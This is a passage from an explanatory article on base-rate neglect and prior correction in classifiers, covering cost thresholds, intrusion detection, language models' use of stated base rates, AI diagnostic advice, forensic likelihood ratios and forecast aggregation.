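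Saerens and colleagues note that minimax amounts to applying Bayes' rule with the least favourable prior, the one at which even the best rule makes the most errors. If the two classes' score distributions mirror each other, that prior is 50% and minimax agrees with the likelihood-only judgement, but otherwise the prior can differ from 50%. Suppose healthy people's scores on a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while sick people's scores are concentrated towards 1, with a density of 2x at score x. Using likelihoods alone, we would call everyone above 0.5 sick, and be wrong about 25% of sick people and 50% of healthy ones. The minimax cut-off is 0.62, which gives 38% errors in each group and corresponds to a 45% prior probability of being sick.

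The argument is also too cautious when people know something about prevalence. If a disease affects between 0.5% and 2% of people, there is little reason to guard against a population in which half have it. An output of 90% from balanced training then corresponds to a probability between 4% and 16%, and the program can report that range. Although minimax limits the number of wrong decisions, it does not make 90% a correct probability.

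### Costs belong in the threshold

People usually want to catch rare cases because missing one does more harm than a false alarm. Among 1,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, the rule in the table misses one of the ten sick people and raises 99 false alarms, while classifying everyone as healthy misses all ten and raises no false alarms. The rule is better if a miss does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm.

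A program can take this into account without altering any probability. It should raise an alarm when the expected cost of staying silent is higher, which happens when

probability of a positive case > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so a patient with an 8% chance of cancer should have further tests. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and the same patient should not. Tasche's version of the formula swaps the terms for misses and false alarms, apparently by mistake, since it would make alarms rarer as misses became worse.

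Some developers get a similar effect by training on balanced data and raising an alarm whenever the output is above 50%. At a prevalence of 1%, an output of 50% means a true probability of 1%, so these developers have in effect decided that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the prevalence rises to 10%, the implied ratio falls to 9, although missing a cancer is no less harmful. Accounting for costs only in the threshold avoids this. It also lets a hospital and an insurer with different costs use the same probability, and anyone check that probability against what happened to the patients.

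### Intrusion detection

A low base rate can make it difficult for security software to detect break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two daily intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is therefore about 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000.

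Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an extremely low false-alarm rate to be useful here:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Lowering the hit rate from 100% to 70% makes little difference, but raising the false-alarm rate a hundredfold makes nearly every alarm false. Axelsson groups each day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day, compared with two real ones. A detector that was right 99% of the time for both intrusions and normal activity would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the likelihood ratio must be 50,000.

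The absence of an alarm is hardly informative either. An event that triggers no alarm has at least a 99.998% chance of being harmless, but that would also be true if the detector never raised an alarm.

Correcting the prior can stop the software from presenting a 2% chance as near certainty, but it adds no evidence, so it cannot make more of the alarms real. For that, developers have to find features that are much rarer in normal activity. Those features may not work for long. In one evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply for unknown kinds of attack, so the prior-shift assumption failed too.

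True attacks are still rare among security alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites figures from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks, or about two to 13 a day. Another 27% of alerts were attempts that failed, and 49% had correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still treats the low base rate as a main cause of excessive alerts.

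Some developers now use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to screen alerts before an analyst sees them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test in which a model closed about 90% of false alarms, reducing them from 33 a day to about three. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed attack would do, and the paper calls missed attacks the most expensive error in security.

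More than half of the alerts in that test showed an attack, so the results are weak evidence of how common real attacks would be in the remaining queue in practice. A second filter's prior is the share of real attacks among the alerts it receives. If 1 in 10,000 of those alerts is a real attack, a model with the same error rates would leave a queue in which roughly 1 alert in 2,000 is a real attack.

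### Do language models use a stated base rate?

The correction is harder to apply to language models because they weren't trained on labelled cases with known proportions for the task, so there is no known training prior to divide by. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested ten models on whether French court decisions contained an implicit reference to a law. The correct answer was yes for 44% of the cases, but the models labelled between 22% and 96% of them yes, depending on the model.

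A developer can instead state the base rate in the instructions and hope that the model uses it. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Later models do much better when the problem states all the numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models new scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and a test whose hit and false-alarm rates were either 90% and 10% or 80% and 5%. The models included GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. When they gave a single answer, their prior weights were close to 1 and their errors were small.

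The models did less well when Jhang put the numbers into short stories. gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length before answering, was off by an average of 0.07 percentage points. Four models that answered without such reasoning were off by 11 to 26 points, averaged over several answer scales. Qwen3-8B had the largest error. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gave a number close to one of the story's three numbers in 14 of 32 cases, rather like the people who repeat a test's hit rate.

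Much of the difficulty seems to be in the calculation. In a later experiment with four models of this kind, asking them to work through the arithmetic reduced the average error from 5.1 points to 0.8. Jhang's averages don't show how much of the original error came from neglecting the base rate, since a model that misjudged the evidence would also give wrong answers.

These problems also supply the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but a classifier normally has to judge the strength of the evidence for itself. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six small models (4 to 12 billion parameters) under those conditions. The models judged whether German texts were by a person or an AI, and the instructions said that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds from 1/4 to 4, so a model's odds that any given text is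 by an AI should rise 16-fold.

Laubrock calculated the odds from the probabilities the models gave to the words for "AI" and "human". Before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, all six models adjusted too little for the base rate. Their shifts in log odds were 6% to 51% of the correct size, or prior weights of 0.06 to 0.51. After that training, five of the six adjusted too much, with weights between 1.3 and 3.9, while the sixth stayed at about 0.4. If a text had no clues either way and the correct answers were 20% and 80%, a model with a weight of 0.5 would answer 33% and 67%, and a model with a weight of 2 would answer 6% and 94%.

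The weights also depended on wording. When the instructions named the human share before the AI share, the shift in one trained model, Gemma 3 4B, fell by almost half, though it was still twice the correct size. Part of the overreaction occurs because the trained models generally give more extreme odds, in response to the texts as well as the base rate. Calibration might correct that part, but a developer could not use one formula for all six models, or trust a correction after changing the wording.

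Other tests have also found partial or inconsistent use of priors:

- *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o whether someone was a doctor or a nurse. Both combined the base rates with the evidence, though not in the ideal proportions. They then judged another person incompetent and immoral for using base rates in the same way.
- Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs across a range of tasks.
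- *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models changed their beliefs more nearly as the theorem requires. Its measure was a correlation between expected and actual changes, however, and a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score perfectly.

A developer can apply Bayes' rule in ordinary code instead of relying on a language model's arithmetic. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model had a strong prior belief in a hypothesis. After reading new evidence, it put the probability at 0.51, as if it had held no prior belief. When a program combined the prior with the model's judgement of the evidence alone, the result was 0.74.

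Correcting a model's output for the base rate works only if the output doesn't already account for it. Suppose a model has already allowed for a base rate of 1% and outputs a probability of 8%. A program that assumes the model was trained on balanced classes will apply the correction again and reduce the probability to 0.09%.

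## Classifier outputs that people read and combine

When a person acts on a classifier's output, the program and the person can each mishandle the base rate, and an error in one can carry over to the other. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 adults in the UK to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue. Each patient had some of ten symptoms, none of which pointed clearly to one disease. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease, influenza as common and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Participants chose a disease, saw an AI tool's diagnosis and could then change their answer.

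Everyone used two tools, each for 60 patients. The researchers trained one tool on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue, as might happen if a developer collected the data during an outbreak. The balanced tool was more accurate on test cases (82% against 73%), but the researchers chose patients so that each tool was right exactly half the time. Differences in how people used the tools therefore came from the kinds of mistakes the tools made.

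When a participant's first answer was wrong and the tool was right, the participant switched to the correct answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced tool, but only 12% of the time with the dengue-heavy tool. People seem to have noticed that the dengue-heavy tool diagnosed dengue too often, and then to have mostly ignored it, even when it was right. The table shows their odds of choosing dengue over a cold, calculated from the study's statistical model.

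| | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tool | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Dengue-heavy tool | 0.70 | 1.10 |

As people saw more patients with the dengue-heavy tool, they also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice, while people using the balanced tool chose dengue less often. They seem to have learned a false base rate from the advice, much as people did from skewed samples in Fiedler's experiments.

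Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the dengue-heavy tool amplified base-rate neglect and that the balanced tool reduced it. They found little neglect of dengue's rarity at the start, because participants chose dengue less often than a cold. That standard is lenient, because the model implies that participants diagnosed dengue in about a quarter of patients with ambiguous symptoms before any advice, even though the disease was almost unknown in Europe. The balanced tool is not a neutral standard either, because its training data implied that a third of patients have dengue. The researchers also drew the patients from data with equal numbers of each disease, so a participant who trusted the instructions and never diagnosed dengue would have been wrong about every dengue patient. Some of the reluctance to follow the dengue-heavy tool may have been a sensible use of the base rate.

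People learning to build classifiers misjudge them too. Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, gave 98 people on introductory machine-learning courses a version of the question Casscells and colleagues asked Harvard doctors. In the question, a program detects every photo of a lion but also flags 5% of the photos without one, and 1 photo in 1,000 shows a lion. The program's precision, the share of flagged photos that really show a lion, is about 2%. Given seven options, 39% of the learners chose 2% and 32% chose 95%.

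Another 153 learners answered the same question and one about diseased tomato bushes that used counts. Half were right about the lions and 58% about the tomatoes. The counts helped so little perhaps because they came from different totals, 5 out of 100 healthy bushes and 1 out of 1,000 bushes overall, which means they were not natural frequencies. High-school computer science teachers did worst, with 9 of 34 right about the lions and 8 of 34 about the tomatoes.

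### What a program can report

The learners had to work out the precision from the program's error rates. A program can do this calculation for its users, but it can report a result in several ways, and each can lead to a different mistake. Suppose 1% of patients are sick, and a scan shows a feature that occurs in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, a likelihood ratio of 9. Of every 1,000 patients, 9 of the 10 sick ones and 99 of the 990 healthy ones will have the feature.

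| What the program reports | Who supplies the base rate | A mistake it invites | Answer after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior: an 8% chance of disease | The program | Applying the base rate again | 0.1% |
| Likelihood ratio: the feature is 9 times as probable in sick people | The reader | Reading 9 as the odds of disease | 90% |
| Counts: 9 of 108 past patients with this feature were sick | The past cases | Using the counts for a different population | 8%, even where 50% is correct |

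The first mistake is double counting, which people can do as well as programs. A reader who remembers that the disease is rare, and assumes that the program's output doesn't account for this, multiplies the odds by 1/99 again and reduces 8% to about 0.1%. People who have learned about base-rate neglect may be especially prone to this, because they have been taught to adjust for the base rate. Including the assumed base rate in the output can prevent the mistake, for example "8%, if 1% of patients like this one are sick". A doctor at a clinic where 10% of patients are sick can then replace the 1% with 10% and get about 50%.

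Readers can also double count evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but background information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. If a radiologist and an AI both respond to the same shadow on a scan, their opinions are largely the same piece of evidence. Someone who counts them separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, will raise a 1% prior to 45%, when the correct answer is still 8%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI.

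Counts have the advantages of natural frequencies, and they also show how much data a figure is based on. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, recommend them for programs that learn rules from data, such as a rule that English-language films from 2006 have good ratings. The program would report that 80 of the 100 English-language films from 2006 had good ratings, instead of giving the rule a confidence of 80%. People tend to pay too much attention to the percentage and too little to the number of cases. The recommendation is based on general psychological research, and Kliegr and colleagues did not test it on users of such programs.

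Counts from a balanced test set are normalised frequencies, so they lack this advantage. In an example from Mike and Hazzan, a program sorts 500 photos of cats and 500 of dogs. Of the 505 photos it labels as cats, 480 show cats, a precision of 95%. In a collection where only 1 photo in 100 shows a cat, the same program's precision would be 16%.

### Likelihood ratios in court

Reporting a likelihood ratio makes most sense when the reader knows something about the prior that the program or expert does not. Forensic science is the best-developed example. An expert compares a recorded voice with a suspect's and reports how much more probable the similarities are if the suspect is the speaker than if someone else is. The court supplies the prior from the other evidence. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 1,000. If the suspect is one of 10,001 people equally likely to be the speaker, the prior odds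 are 1 to 10,000 and the posterior probability is 9%. If other evidence leaves only 11 such people, the posterior probability is 99%. An expert who reported a posterior would have to judge the other evidence, which is the court's job.

Courts can accept such reports without using Bayes' rule to reach their verdicts. According to *Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014), lawyers are far from understanding how different these two proposals are. The paper also accepts that courts should be wary of "a false air of authority", because a likelihood ratio depends on many assumptions, some of them very uncertain. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology go further and warn against using likelihood ratios indiscriminately, though they think the ratios may be suitable where any two people's assessments would hardly differ, according to Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in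 Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method*.

Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers on how well lay people understand these reports. In many of the experiments, participants gave a probability before and after hearing the expert. Dividing their posterior odds by their prior odds gives the effective likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence moved them. It was almost always far lower than the ratio the expert presented. When that ratio was a million, the median effective ratio was often below ten. For someone who gives the prior full weight, this corresponds to an evidence weight below one sixth, so the typical result looks much more like conservatism than base-rate neglect.

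Some of this caution may be justified. If a laboratory mixes up samples and wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 100 cases, a reported match can't have a likelihood ratio much above 100, however rare the DNA profile is. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, an experiment with 541 people, participants gave the same ratio less weight when it described a shoeprint than when it described DNA. Several studies also asked about guilt, and a juror can accept that the DNA is the defendant's but doubt that the defendant committed the crime. When people answer in whole percentages from 1% to 99%, their effective ratio can't exceed 9,801, but the ratios were also low when people answered in odds.

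But misunderstanding is common too. In one experiment, people judged evidence with likelihood ratios of 5 and 55 to be about equally strong, and likewise evidence with ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000. In another, when an expert described evidence with a ratio of 5.5 as "weak or limited" support, 64% of participants treated it as evidence for the other side, compared with 13% when they heard the number. Putting little weight on the prior can also make weak supporting evidence lower a belief, but that would not explain why the wording mattered so much.

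The prosecutor's fallacy is a likelihood-only judgement in which someone reads the likelihood ratio as the odds that the suspect is the source. Estimates of how often people commit it depend heavily on how researchers test for it. When participants gave their own probabilities, between 8% and 17% of those who heard a likelihood ratio gave answers that fit the fallacy. In another experiment, participants judged whether a statement containing the fallacy was correct, and 93% of those who had heard a likelihood ratio failed to reject it. Morrison and colleagues suggest that some people accepted such statements because they sounded like the testimony.

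*Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) showed people a video of an expert presenting a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. For some participants, the expert also explained what the ratio meant. Answers from people who started from even odds could not be interpreted, because for them the correct answer is the same as the fallacy of taking the ratio itself as the final odds. Among the rest, 7 of the 232 people who heard the explanation used the ratio correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it. The answers of 31 people who heard the explanation and 47 who did not were consistent with the fallacy, so the explanation did not clearly reduce it.

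None of the formats in the review, including verbal ones, produced consistently better answers. In one experiment, participants received a chart that converted each possible prior into a posterior, but they still gave the evidence too little weight. Reporting a likelihood ratio leaves the prior to the person who should supply it, but most people then need help with the calculation.

### Combining reports that share a prior

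Likelihood ratios have another advantage when someone has to combine several reports. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* gives the example of a patient, Jane, whose doctor tells her she has a 70% chance of having a disease that affects 15% of people. A second doctor, using a different test, puts the chance at 60%. If the tests' errors are independent, the right way to combine the two estimates depends on how much each doctor has already accounted for the 15% base rate.

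| What both doctors did with the base rate | Combined odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Used it fully | 7/3 × 3/2 ÷ 15/85 | 95% |
| Gave it half weight | 7/3 × 3/2 | 78% |
| Ignored it | 7/3 × 3/2 × 15/85 | 38% |

If both doctors used the base rate fully, multiplying their odds counts it twice, so Jane has to divide by the prior odds once. If both ignored it, she has to multiply by the prior odds. She can't tell from the reports alone which to do. If the doctors had given her likelihood ratios, she could have multiplied them together and then by the prior odds, counting the base rate once.

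Bayesian networks, the programs for which Judea Pearl developed his method of keeping probabilities and likelihoods separate, follow this principle. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a flu outbreak. During an outbreak, 30% of patients have flu, and otherwise 5% do. A test is positive for 90% of patients with flu and 10% of the others. After one patient tests positive, the network works out the probabilities of flu and of an outbreak by passing messages between them:

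1. The outbreak estimate sends down a prior for flu: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%.
2. The test sends up the likelihoods of a positive result, 0.9 with flu and 0.1 without, a ratio of 9.
3. The network multiplies the prior odds of flu, 1/9, by 9. The patient now has a 50% chance of flu.
4. The network converts the test's likelihoods into likelihoods for the outbreak. A positive result has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 during an outbreak and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 otherwise. This ratio of 2.4 raises the probability of an outbreak from 20% to 38%.

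The network sends the likelihoods for flu back up to the outbreak, not the 50% posterior. If it sent the posterior instead, that would count equally for and against flu, and the probability of an outbreak would stay at 20%, even though the test had raised the probability of flu fivefold. The posterior doesn't show this increase because it also includes the low prior, which came from the outbreak estimate. To recover the evidence, the network would have to divide the posterior odds, 1, by the prior odds it had sent down, 1/9.

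People find this division harder because they seldom know what went into someone else's opinion. If a radiologist agrees with an AI after seeing its output, a colleague can't tell whether the radiologist saw something new or was persuaded by the AI. It helps if the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the output. But even when people exchange likelihoods, anyone who combines two reports based on the same shadow will still count it twice.

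### When base-rate neglect helps

Sometimes the person combining the reports receives only posteriors and doesn't know the base rate. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* examines this situation and finds that partial neglect can improve the combined forecast. The model has two experts who know the same base rate and give it the same prior weight, a. Each sees separate evidence, and the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. The correct combination is then

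combined odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds × (prior odds)^(1 − 2a)

When a is one half, the last term equals 1 and drops out. Each expert has given the prior half its weight, so together they have counted it exactly once. Anyone can then combine their forecasts correctly by multiplying the odds, without knowing the base rate. No method can guarantee such accuracy when both experts follow Bayes' rule. The paper measures a method by the average squared difference between its forecast and that of someone who knows everything, in the situation where the method does worst. This error is at least 0.0225 with Bayesian experts, equivalent to a typical error of 15 percentage points, and practically zero with experts who give the prior half weight.

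The benefit comes from the missing base rate, since neglect makes each expert's own forecast worse. It disappears if there is only one expert, or if the person combining the forecasts knows the base rate and how much weight the experts gave it. It also disappears if that person averages the two forecasts, because in the model more neglect never makes the average better. The ideal weight also depends on the number of experts. By the same algebra, ten experts should each give the base rate a weight of one tenth, and if each gave it one half, they would count it five times in total. If the experts' evidence can overlap in unknown ways, no method works well in the worst case.

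The researchers tested the model on the 291 people described earlier, whose average prior weight was 0.45. Each person answered 60 questions about which of two boxes a red or blue ball had come from. The researchers then paired different people's answers as if they were two experts' forecasts. Only 25% of the answers showed partial neglect. Another 57% fell outside the range between complete neglect and Bayes' rule, including the 19% of all answers in which people just repeated the prior.

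Across the whole sample, the benefit disappeared. Simple averaging worked best, with a typical error of 25 percentage points. When the researchers replaced people's answers with those given by Bayes' rule, the error from averaging fell to about 10 points, with a reduction in every combination of problems they tested. Neglect helped only when they selected pairs whose answers all lay between complete neglect and Bayes' rule. The best method then had a typical error of 7.9 points, compared with 8.2 for pairs who had answered every question correctly, though the two groups of pairs had not necessarily faced the same problems. The average weight of 0.45 was close to the ideal for two experts, but too many answers fell outside the model for that to help.
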